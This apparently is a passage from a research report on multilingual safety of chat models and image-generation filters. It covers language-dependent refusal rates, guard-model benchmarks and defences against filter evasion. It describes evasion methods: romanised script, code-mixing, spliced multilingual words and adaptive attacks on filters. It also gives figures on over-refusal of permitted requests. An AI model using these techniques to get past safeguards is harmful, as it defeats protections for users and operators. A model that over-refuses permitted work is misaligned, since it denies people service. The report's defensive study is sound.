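They tested 16 chat models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families, each with up to four randomness settings, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered MultiJail's 315 requests ten times in each of ten languages, for about 1.9 million responses in total. Another language model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each response was safe. On a sample of 300 responses, its safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched those of two human evaluators 93.2% and 96.6% of the time.

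The probability that model *j* responds safely to request *i* in language *l* is

P(safe) = σ( αᵢ [ (θⱼ + δⱼₗ) − (βᵢ + γₗ + τᵢₗ) ] )

| Term | What it stands for |
|---|---|
| θⱼ | the model's general safety |
| δⱼₗ | how much safer or less safe that model is in this language |
| βᵢ | how hard the request is to handle safely, measured in English |
| γₗ | how hard the language is for all the models |
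| τᵢₗ | the extra difficulty of this one request in this one language |
| αᵢ | how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones |
| σ | the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1 |

The formula subtracts difficulty from ability. In an invented example, a model has θ = 2 and a request has β = 1 and α = 2. In English, where δ, γ and τ are zero by definition, the chance of a safe response is σ(2), or 88%. If δ is −0.2 and γ is 0.3 in Swahili, the chance falls to σ(1), or 73%. If this request also has τ = 0.5 in Swahili, perhaps because a key word has no good equivalent, the chance falls to σ(0), or 50%.

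Many combinations of these terms could fit the same data. If every request is harder in Swahili, for instance, the cause could be one large γ or 315 separate values of τ. The researchers therefore chose 40 requests that seemed to behave alike in all the languages and used them as a fixed reference point. They also kept τ near zero unless the responses clearly required a different value.

English was the least safe language for 22 of the 61 configurations, although many studies have found chat models less safe in low-resource languages. These were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek ones and two of the five Claude ones. Grok gave unsafe responses to 22.0% of requests in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models often had their highest failure rates in Swahili or Javanese, which is consistent with the earlier studies. The count depends heavily on which companies' models a study includes,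 so it doesn't mean that a third of all chat models are least safe in English.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether the Grok models gave safe answers in Bengali because they hadn't understood the question, and found signs of incomprehension in only 2.2% of Grok's responses. They don't know what causes the reversal, which also appeared in 22 of 53 configurations on a second collection of requests.

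Translation quality explained little of the request-specific gap, τ. Automatic translation ratings had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ, so they explained about 1% of its variation. Most of the translations that native speakers rated were good, so poor ones could affect only a few requests. The effect on those requests was large, with an average τ of 0.58, compared with 0.13 for requests with good translations.

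Some requests were much harder or easier in another language, even when translated perfectly. Native speakers looked at 30 of these and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12, such as a reference to an American institution or wording that sounded less threatening in their language. Thirty hand-picked cases are too few to show how common such mismatches are.

Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, where each model gave both safe and unsafe responses across ten tries for more of the requests. A tester who asked once could easily report the wrong result, and someone trying to get an unsafe response could ask again.

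The choice of requests and models limits these conclusions. GPT-5.2 rated the hostility of all 315 requests and scored 45 as harmless or mostly harmless, including one about protecting credit card details from criminals. Refusing such a request counts as safe in the study, but a user would call it a mistake. Most of the models tested were small and fast, such as GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none is a flagship model of late 2026.

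### What carries over to classifiers

The Stanford study tested whether chat models refuse harmful requests, not whether separate classifiers detect them. This difference matters because a classifier usually lets through a prompt in a language it can't process, while a chat model can't help with such a request and so appears safe.

Kabir and colleagues observed both effects in one model. Cohere's Command A+ labelled 87.8% of unsafe Bangla prompts as safe when they were written in Latin letters, compared with 49.2% in Bangla script. Yet as a chat model it complied with fewer harmful requests when they were in Latin letters (17.8%, compared with 32.0% in Bangla script), apparently because it often failed to understand them. So the finding that some models are least safe in English doesn't show that filters work well in other languages.

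The method applies to filters better than the finding does. A filter also has a general skill level, prompts that are hard for it, languages that it handles badly and particular prompts that it misses in only one language. Replacing "responds safely" with "blocks the prompt" would adapt the formula to filters, and testers could then see whether a service's problem with Hausa comes from the language as a whole or from a few words. For an image service, they would also need a second calculation for the image model.

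### CREST: from 13 languages to 100

Bansal and Mishra built their classifier, CREST, without collecting examples in every language. It uses XLM-R, a text encoder trained on ordinary text in 100 languages. XLM-R produces similar embeddings for text in related languages, so safety training in one language should partly work for those related to it.

To find the neighbours, the researchers translated MultiJail into all 100 languages and averaged the embeddings for each language. A clustering program sorted the averages into eight groups, and the researchers picked 13 languages with plenty of text, one or two from each group. They translated about 30,000 labelled English examples into the other 12 languages and trained the classifier on the originals and translations together. The larger version has about 0.5 billion weights, which is small for a guard model.

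CREST's results, like those of most guard models, are F1 scores. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are really unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe prompts that the filter flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Across six collections of prompts, the larger CREST model averaged 86.3 out of 100 in English. In 11 languages missing from its safety training, its averages ranged from 82.6 (Icelandic) to 86.3 (Javanese), with Hausa at 83.9. In French, Italian and Portuguese, it did about as well as a similarly sized version of PolyGuard, a model built specifically for 17 languages, even though CREST had no safety training in those three.

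Training directly on a low-resource language didn't help much. In Assamese, a model trained only on Assamese scored 84.7, and one trained only on Hindi scored 83.9. In Sindhi, the Hindi model did slightly better than the one trained on Sindhi.

The language groups matter less than the design suggests. A model trained on Hindi beat one trained on Chinese by 3.6 points on Hindi's relatives, but the Chinese model led by only 0.8 points on languages of East and South-East Asia. A model trained on both languages beat the single-language models in each group.

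The tests on these six collections used machine translation for languages other than English, as the training did. Translated Hausa may be closer to the source English than to anything a person in Kano would type, which would make it easier to classify. Several of the collections also consist mostly or entirely of harmful prompts, so a filter that flagged everything would score well on them. Bansal and Mishra also tested CREST on two collections that reflect local norms. The larger version scored 81.8 on IndicSafe, which covers South Asian languages, but only 56.8 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, where the smaller version scored 69.4. They acknowledge that the weaker result illustrates the limits of translated data.

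### Newer guard models

Other multilingual guard models cover fewer languages than CREST. Meta's Llama Guard 3 supports eight. PolyGuard was trained on 1.9 million examples in 17 languages, including both real conversations and translations. Zhao and colleagues built BabelGuard alongside their benchmark. It can also take a written rule as input and explain which part of the rule a prompt breaks.

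Zhao and colleagues compared these models on several collections. PolyGuardPrompts covers the 17 languages that PolyGuard supports, MultiJail has harmful requests in one language at a time, and CSRT has harmful requests that mix several languages. These are the F1 scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Guard model | PolyGuardPrompts | MultiJail | CSRT (code-mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabelGuard, larger version | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
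| PolyGuard | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard (Nvidia) | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (OpenAI) | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3Guard, largest version | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama Guard 3, larger version | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.63 |

Code-mixing hurts some guards far more than others. Qwen3Guard scores almost the same as PolyGuard on MultiJail but 0.25 lower on CSRT, so a good score on separate languages doesn't guarantee a good score on mixed ones. Llama Guard 4 does worse than its predecessor on two of the three collections.

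Bansal and Mishra report much higher F1 scores on CSRT, including 90.6 out of 100 for PolyGuard and 76.9 for Llama Guard 3. The difference may come partly from how the scores are calculated. If every prompt in CSRT is unsafe, a filter can't raise a false alarm, so its precision is 100%. The F1 scores would then mean that PolyGuard caught 83% of the prompts and Llama Guard 3 caught 62%, close to the 0.81 and 0.61 in the table. By the same calculation, the two versions of CREST caught 86% and 87%. A test with only unsafe prompts can't measure how many innocent code-mixed prompts a filter would refuse.

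*YuFeng-XGuard* reports that PolyGuard's F1 for prompts ranges from 76.6 to 89.9 across the languages of RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes models trained separately for English and ten South Asian languages, which score 86.4 in English and between 83.6 and 85.1 in the others. So with enough examples in each language, the gap between English and the others can shrink to less than three points, at least on tests that resemble the training data.

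The latest results, from November 2026, don't change this conclusion much. In *PGuard* (2026), PolyGuard still had the best score for prompts on PolyGuardPrompts, 0.869. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports 83.1 out of 100 for a small new model that checks a chatbot's answers in 17 languages, against 74.0 for PolyGuard. Its developers had generated extra training data from the model's failures on that same benchmark, so the score probably overstates how well it would do elsewhere.

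F1 scores from different test sets are hard to compare, even when no model has trained on the test data, because F1 depends on how much of the text is unsafe. Only 16.6% of the answers in PolyGuardPrompts are unsafe. A filter that catches 80% of unsafe text and wrongly flags 5% of harmless text would have an F1 of 78 on that set and 86 on one that was half unsafe. The same filter would score lower than on either set on a real image service, where most prompts are probably harmless.

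### Guards and the way people type

Astroware AI instructed its translation models for HaloGuard 1.0 to write Hindi in its own script, never in Latin letters. Many Hindi speakers use Latin letters online, so a guard's list of supported languages can include Hindi even if the guard was never trained on Hindi written that way.

Kabir and colleagues measured the effect of that choice for Bangla. They took 2,049 prompts and produced three versions of each, one in Bangla script, one in Latin letters and one with about 40% of the words replaced by English, Hindi or Urdu ones. The meaning was supposed to stay the same. The table gives the pass rate for the 1,351 unsafe prompts:

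| Guard model | Bangla script | Code-mixed | Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| PolyGuard | 32.7% | 35.2% | 60.4% |
| IndicGuard | 30.3% | 32.3% | 62.9% |
| BanglaShield | 0.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

Changing the alphabet weakened PolyGuard and IndicGuard much more than mixing languages did. Replacing words lowered their scores by only two to three points, while writing the prompts in Latin letters roughly doubled the share of unsafe prompts that got through. Llama Guard 3 missed more than half of the unsafe prompts in every version.

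BanglaShield, the team's own classifier, trained on all three versions of the prompts (Bangla script, Latin letters and mixed). A classifier trained only on Bangla script scored 87.2 on that script and 76.3 on mixed prompts, but only 39.4 on Latin letters. BanglaShield's near-zero pass rates call for some caution. The harmless prompts were mostly product complaints, which look nothing like harmful requests, so the classifier could separate the two without capturing much of their meaning. Its training prompts also came from the same six sources as the test prompts.

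The other guards' rates may be somewhat too high, because 314 of the unsafe prompts were merely insulting and a guard could reasonably let them through. Programs produced the mixed and Latin-letter versions and nobody checked them by hand, so some may not read like anything a Bangla speaker would write. But each guard received the same prompts, so the differences between guards are still informative.

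There appears to be no published test of CREST, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard, Llama Guard or the newer models on macaronic words. *MacPrompt* tested Latent Guard and a classifier built on BERT, neither of which was designed for many languages. A multilingual guard might do better, since "uccoisegeljaros" combines pieces from four languages with plenty of training text. But the word's spelling is less familiar than romanised Bangla, which people type every day and which two of these guards already miss about 60% of the time.

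## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

A service whose text filter can't interpret "uccoisegeljaros" can still withhold the picture. It can also check the image model's representation of the prompt, restate the prompt in plain words, train its filters on mixed text or change the image model. Each method should stop some spliced prompts, but most will also block or spoil requests from people who aren't trying to evade the filters.

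### Checking the finished picture

The prompt's language makes little difference to an output filter, because "a bird on a branch", "ein Vogel auf einem Ast" and "an uccoisegeljaros on a branch" should all produce similar pictures. The attacker also wants people to be able to recognise the bird, and a good classifier can usually recognise it too.

Current classifiers are less dependable than this suggests. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated pictures as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. Stable Diffusion's safety checker agreed with their labels on 59.0% of the pictures, where random guessing would give about 50%. A classifier from the Unsafe Diffusion research project agreed on 73.5%, and OpenAI's Moderation API on 89.2%. The errors include both missed unsafe pictures and false alarms, so these figures don't show what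 share of unsafe pictures each classifier would let through.

Many classifiers also cover only a few subjects. According to *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), the widely used NudeNet detects only nudity, and Q16, which looks for inappropriate pictures in general, misses the nuances of categories such as propaganda. The paper instead uses Qwen3-VL-8B, a language model that accepts pictures, and asks it whether a picture contains anything from ten categories. An operator could add birds to such a filter by editing the question, but a model with about 8 billion weights needs more computing power than a small classifier.

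Some pictures show behaviour that breaks a law or custom only in certain places. Students in the PLACES project reported pictures of people keeping peacocks as pets in India, which is illegal, and of people wearing sandals inside a temple. Rastogi and colleagues note that existing image classifiers often disagreed with the students' judgements. A bird classifier would easily detect the peacock, but the picture may not show which country's law applies.

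An output filter also works only after the service has paid to generate a picture. Yang, Gao and colleagues (2024) reported in *GuardT2I* that Stable Diffusion 1.5 took 17.8 seconds to generate an image and its safety checker took 0.13 seconds. The main expense is therefore generating pictures that the service then discards. If it discards 1% of its pictures, it wastes about 1% of its generation costs, although an attacker who submits thousands of prompts could increase that waste.

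### Turning the picture back into words

Millière suggests checking each picture against a keyword list after it is generated. A service could calculate the picture's CLIP embedding, retrieve the words with the nearest embeddings and compare them with its list. For a picture made from "uccoisegeljaros", the search might return "bird", "sparrow", "branch" and "feather", and an English list containing any of these words would block the picture. Operators could block a new subject by adding a word to the list, without training a classifier.

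Millière didn't test the idea. One likely weakness is that the nearest words describe whatever dominates the picture. For a mountain landscape with a small heron beside a lake, the ten nearest words might all be about water, rocks and weather. Retrieving more words might bring up "heron", but it might also bring up "bird" for a picture of an empty lake.

OpenAI uses a related check for video. According to its *Sora 2 System Card*, safety models examine the prompt, frames from the finished video, transcripts of its audio and written descriptions of its scenes. A description could mention the heron even if the bird fills very little of the frame, but a careless one could leave it out.

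### Reading the generator's embedding

A service can also intervene before there is a picture, by examining the embedding that will guide it. Yang and colleagues' filter, GuardT2I, turns that embedding back into a sentence. They ran 10 million captions through the image model's text encoder and trained a language model to reproduce each caption from its embedding. The training reduces

loss = −Σₜ log *p*(*y*ₜ | *y*₀, …, *y*ₜ₋₁, *e*)

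where *e* is the embedding and *y*ₜ is token number *t* of the caption. The loss falls as the model gives a higher probability to each correct token.

GuardT2I recovers an ordinary prompt almost unchanged. In one of the team's examples, it recovered "A white teddy bear wearing a birthday hat" word for word. If the encoder gives "an uccoisegeljaros on a branch" an embedding close to that of the plain English, GuardT2I should recover something like "a bird on a branch". It blocks a prompt if the recovered sentence contains a listed word or differs too much in meaning from what the user typed.

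Comparing the two sentences detects unsafe prompts far better than the word list does. Yang and colleagues measured both using AUROC, the chance that a method rates a randomly chosen unsafe prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing scores 50%. Across four sets of unsafe prompts, the word list averaged 59.7%, the comparison 94.6% and the two combined 95.6%.

This should make GuardT2I good at catching splices, because almost no English sentence resembles "uccoisegeljaros". But it may also flag harmless words the language model can't reproduce. Yang and colleagues found that it sometimes flags harmless prompts with rare terms. They consider this less serious because the image model draws those terms poorly anyway.

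Code-mixed prompts could run into the same problem. If the encoder hasn't learned the Hausa word "dabbobi" (animals), the recovered sentence will probably contain something else in its place, and the comparison may flag the prompt. Even a correct recovery, with "animals" in place of "dabbobi", could count as a mismatch if the comparison model handles only English well.

GuardT2I produces many false alarms when it is set to catch nearly all unsafe prompts. To catch 95% of the unsafe prompts in its developers' six test sets, it had to flag an average of 19.3% of harmless prompts. The figure was below 1% for one set and 41.7% for another. OpenAI's text moderation did worse, flagging an average of 27.6%.

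### Looking inside the encoder

*AEIOU* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter of the same name that checks the prompt at an earlier stage. Each layer of a text encoder contains several attention heads, components that gather different information from the prompt, and the encoder then merges their outputs. Wang, Chen and colleagues argue that after merging, the rest of the prompt can obscure signs of a forbidden subject, so their filter examines the heads separately.

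For each head, AEIOU finds the direction that best separates forbidden training prompts from harmless ones. It then scores a new prompt by how far the heads' outputs point in those directions, averaged over all the heads:

score = (1 / *LH*) Σ (*c* · *u*) / ‖*u*‖

*L* is the number of layers and *H* is the number of heads per layer. For each head, *c* is the output for the prompt and *u* is the forbidden direction. The filter blocks prompts that score above a threshold. For the service that forbids birds, developers would calculate the directions from prompts about birds and prompts about other things.

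Wang and colleagues compared AEIOU with eight other filters on more than 33,000 prompts. These are some of the results:

| Filter | Unsafe prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 29.8% | 0.1% | 1,288 ms |
| Azure AI Content Safety (Microsoft) | 47.6% | 1.2% | 923 ms |
| Latent Guard | 50.2% | 14.0% | 168 ms |
| GuardT2I | 71.0% | 7.8% | 352 ms |
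| AEIOU on a CLIP encoder | 98.3% | 0.9% | 0.6 ms |
| AEIOU on a T5 encoder | 97.3% | 1.0% | 6.7 ms |

The comparison favours AEIOU because it was trained on 2,000 prompts from the same collections as the test prompts. The harmless prompts were photo captions, and the team removed any that contained sensitive words. Real prompts have more artists' names, misspellings and mixed languages, so false alarms would probably be more common on a working service. Many of the unsafe prompts came from I2P, a collection in which the wording is often mild even when the resulting image is unsafe. OpenAI's text filter caught only 2% of the milder I2P prompts and 6% of the harsher ones.

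AEIOU's results on disguised prompts are more relevant to splicing. A version trained without any disguised prompts still caught at least 98% of those produced by each of five attack methods. None of the five relies on words spliced from several languages, but the result suggests that developers don't have to anticipate every disguise. If the encoder combines the fragments of "uccoisegeljaros" into something birdlike, this may be detectable in some of the encoder's attention heads. But the generator might still draw a bird from a signal too weak to reach the filter's threshold.

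AEIOU and GuardT2I both need access to the image model's text encoder. A company can provide that access for its own model, but GPT-4o may not have a separate encoder, and a system without one would need a different version of either filter.

### Putting the prompt into plain words

A language model could also restate every prompt in plain English before the service checks it. "An uccoisegeljaros on a branch" would become "a bird on a branch", which a simple keyword list containing "bird" would block. Ordinary German and Spanish prompts would also become English, so the service could rely on its best-trained filter.

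If the language model guesses wrong, the outcome depends on which text the service gives to the image generator:

| Language model's version of "uccoisegeljaros" | Service draws from the original prompt | Service draws from the new version |
|---|---|---|
| "bird" | Prompt blocked | Prompt blocked |
| "jar" | Probably a bird | A jar |
| Left unchanged | Probably a bird | Probably a bird |

Drawing from the new version is safer because a wrong guess by the language model spoils the attack, but wrong guesses also spoil innocent requests. The service could tell the model to drop any word it doesn't recognise. This would stop the splice in the last row, but it would also remove unfamiliar surnames and the names of local dishes.

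Wrong guesses are likely to be most common in languages with little training text. Bansal and Mishra note that even the best translation systems have difficulty with these languages. A small spelling difference can also cause a wrong guess. One prompt in PLACES was "masala dose", the Kannada name for a filled pancake that English menus usually call "masala dosa". A model that took "dose" for an English word might send the generator a prompt for medicine.

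Some rewriters deliberately change a prompt's meaning. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, describes POSI, a small language model trained to convert unsafe prompts into safe ones. In the bird-forbidding service, it might turn a request for a bird into one for a squirrel. According to the survey, POSI handles only openly unsafe prompts, not disguised ones, so a splice could pass through unchanged.

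Some current services already pass the prompt through a language model before it reaches the image generator. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can search the web and turn a basic prompt into a "well-researched and thought-through final image". Such a model might work out that "uccoisegeljaros" means birds and refuse. But it might also give the generator a clear description of a bird, which would help the attacker unless a filter checks the new text. The safety reasoning model in *ChatGPT Images 2.5* should check that description too, since it examines all text going into the generator.

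### Training filters on mixed and spliced words

Developers could easily create spliced training examples. A program could join pieces of the words for "bird" in 20 languages, put the results into ordinary sentences and label them forbidden. It would also need to splice words for permitted things, such as squirrels and bicycles, and label them allowed. Otherwise the classifier might learn to treat every invented word as forbidden, much as an early version of HaloGuard 1.0 learned to treat non-Latin scripts as suspicious.

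AEIOU needs little training data. With ten training prompts, half of them harmless, it caught 91.7% of unsafe prompts and flagged 2.8% of harmless ones. With 500, the figures were 98.2% and 0.9%.

Wang and colleagues also tested how quickly AEIOU could adapt to a new way of disguising prompts. They attacked it using a copy of the text encoder and full knowledge of how the filter worked. Human judges found that 28 of 100 target prompts led to a forbidden picture. The team then added 25 successful attack prompts to the training data, gave each 50 times the usual weight and attacked again, and the success rate fell to 6%.

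A service that found spliced words in its records could retrain its filter in the same way. The experiment doesn't show whether examples made from Italian and German would help with splices made from Hausa and Tamil. Filters may need less special training for ordinary code-mixing, since CREST did well on it after training on separate languages.

More training on disguised words could also make a filter block more harmless prompts. Bansal and Mishra report that the two versions of CREST scored about 93 out of 100 on MultiJail, but only 67.0 and 69.8 on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous. Adding thousands of disguised forbidden words to the training data might lower scores on tests like XSTest further, because a classifier could learn to flag unfamiliar spellings. Developers would need to test it on names, typing errors and everyday mixed-language prompts as well as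 on splices.

### Removing the concept from the model

ESD, one of the concept-removal methods tested in *MacPrompt*, retrains an image model against an unchanged copy of itself. At each step of drawing a picture, a diffusion model predicts the noise that it should remove. Write ε(bird) for the copy's prediction when the prompt is "bird", and ε(none) for its prediction without a prompt. ESD trains the new model to respond to "bird" with

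ε(none) − η [ ε(bird) − ε(none) ]

The bracketed term is the difference the word makes, which normally pushes the picture towards a bird. ESD reverses that push, and η controls how strongly. SLD instead steers each picture away from the forbidden concept during generation.

ESD's training uses only the word "bird", so it may have much less effect on a spliced word with a different embedding. The model may also keep much of what it learned about beaks, feathers and wings, and a prompt could draw on that knowledge without using the word "bird".

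Leaving birds out of the original training pictures wouldn't completely solve the problem either. Millière points out that a capable model should be able to build a forbidden scene from harmless parts. Given the prompt "a small feathered animal with a beak and two wings", it might draw something very like a bird, even if it had never trained on a picture of one.

Results differ on how much protection ESD gives. Yang and colleagues tried five sets of adversarial prompts for sexual content on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On average, 61.9% succeeded against ESD and 64.7% against a strong setting of SLD, compared with 11.7% against GuardT2I. Wang and colleagues tested two attack methods and found that ESD cut the success rate of MMA-Diffusion from 75% to 10% and that of SneakyPrompt from 46% to 5%. For the same two methods, Yang and colleagues had reported 66.7% and 28.6% against ESD. The teams used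 different prompts and slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion, but that may not explain such a large gap. Many of the spliced words in *MacPrompt* still worked against ESD.

Both teams warn that concept removal can make ordinary pictures worse, but Yang and colleagues' measurements show little sign of this for ESD. ESD scored 49.2 on FID, which measures how far a set of generated pictures differs from real ones (lower is better). GuardT2I, which doesn't alter the image model, scored 52.1. The two scored almost identically on how well pictures matched prompts. The strong setting of SLD did worse on both measures.

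In models that people can download, concept removal is harder to undo than a separate filter, because it changes the model's weights, while a user can delete the filter from the software. The developer still has to choose the forbidden concepts in advance, and Yang and colleagues argue that the method suits only concepts with clear definitions or enough example pictures.

### What two filters stop together

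Services can combine these defences. Wang and colleagues tested AEIOU and ESD together against an attack designed to get past AEIOU, and none of the 100 target prompts produced a forbidden picture. With AEIOU alone, 28% did, and with ESD alone, 10% did. The attack wasn't designed to defeat both defences, so one that was might do better.

The effect of combining a prompt filter with an output filter depends on whether they miss the same requests:

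share that gets through = share the prompt filter misses × share of the resulting pictures that the output filter misses

Suppose that the prompt filter misses 80% of spliced prompts, every accepted prompt produces a bird, and the output filter by itself would miss 5% of the pictures. If the misses are independent, 0.80 × 0.05 = 4% of the prompts get through both filters. If the prompt filter also misses every prompt whose picture the output filter would miss, 5% get through. Either way, the weak prompt filter adds very little to the output filter.

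Overlap between the filters' misses matters far more when both filters are good. If each misses 5% of prompts, 0.25% get through when the misses are independent, but 5% get through when both miss the same ones. Filters with similar training data may be more likely to share weaknesses. A text filter and a picture filter at least process different material, which is a reason to use one of each.

The output filter's error rate may also differ for spliced prompts. A company that measured a 5% miss rate on clear pictures of robins and pigeons might find that its filter misses 20% of the odd-looking birds that splices sometimes produce. In that case, 16% of the spliced prompts (0.80 × 0.20) would get through.

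Repeated attempts weaken the combination further. If each prompt has a 4% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 20 different splices has about a 56% chance of getting at least one bird. A service can reduce that risk by limiting the number of tries or reviewing accounts with many blocked prompts, but the review would also catch innocent users whose prompts the service keeps blocking by mistake.

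### Who pays for false alarms

Even a small rise in the false-alarm rate affects many people on a busy service. Suppose that it receives a million prompts a day and that 1% are unsafe. The other 990,000 are safe. If the filter wrongly blocks 1% of those, it makes 9,900 mistakes a day. At 3%, it makes 29,700. (These numbers are illustrative too.)

The stricter filter should also stop more unsafe prompts. If it catches an additional 1,000 of the 10,000 unsafe prompts each day, it wrongly blocks about 20 more safe prompts for each extra unsafe one it stops. That might be worth it to prevent a very serious harm, but it would be hard to justify to block images of birds.

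An overall rate can also hide whose prompts get blocked. Suppose that 5% of the safe prompts mix languages, which is 49,500 a day, and that all the additional false alarms are among them. The false-alarm rate for mixed prompts would rise from 1% to 41%, while the rate for other prompts would stay at 1%. The company would see only the overall rise from 1% to 3% unless it measured mixed prompts separately.

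Rastogi and colleagues' results don't suggest that today's filters treat mixed prompts this badly, since ShieldGemma and Perspective API flagged about as many prompts in English as in mixed form. The danger comes from new defences aimed at unusual words. A dictionary check, GuardT2I's comparison and a classifier trained on splices could all block "dabbobi" just as they block "uccoisegeljaros", because neither word fits the English they can handle.

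A bilingual user can often try again in English, but someone who knows little English may have no other way to ask. Explaining the decision would help, and AEIOU can identify the words that contributed most to a prompt's score. In one test, 87 of 100 unsafe prompts produced a forbidden picture, but only five did after Wang and colleagues removed the words AEIOU had identified. A service could show users these words so that they can rephrase an innocent prompt, but attackers would also learn which words to disguise.

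### What OpenAI reports about its safeguards

OpenAI has published figures for the trade-off between unsafe pictures and wrongful refusals. For GPT-4o's image generation, OpenAI (2025) turned thousands of conversations in which outside testers had tried to get around its safeguards into an automated test. It ran the test with prompt and output blocking alone, then added refusals by the chat model:

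| Safeguards | Output that violated policy | Permitted requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and output blocking | 4.5% | 5.9% |
| The same, plus chat model refusals | 2.9% | 14.4% |

The extra layer reduced violations by 1.6 percentage points and raised wrongful refusals by 8.5 points. Ordinary users probably had fewer requests refused, because the test requests came from people deliberately probing the safeguards. But the permitted requests in the test may resemble those that a stricter filter would wrongly block in everyday use.

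OpenAI's later image models have kept the layered approach. The company says that Images 2.0 uses the same safety foundations as Images 1.5, and that by Images 2.5 it had given its safety reasoning model new training to address feedback. It has since published a system card for Images 2.6, which covers the model's safeguards and safety evaluations, according to OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page.

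The GPT-4o results, like those for Images 2.5, don't separate prompts by language, so the 14.4% refusal rate could be similar for everyone or much higher for people who mix Hausa and English. The figures also don't show how often the prompt check and the picture check miss the same request, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much protection the picture check adds against spliced words.
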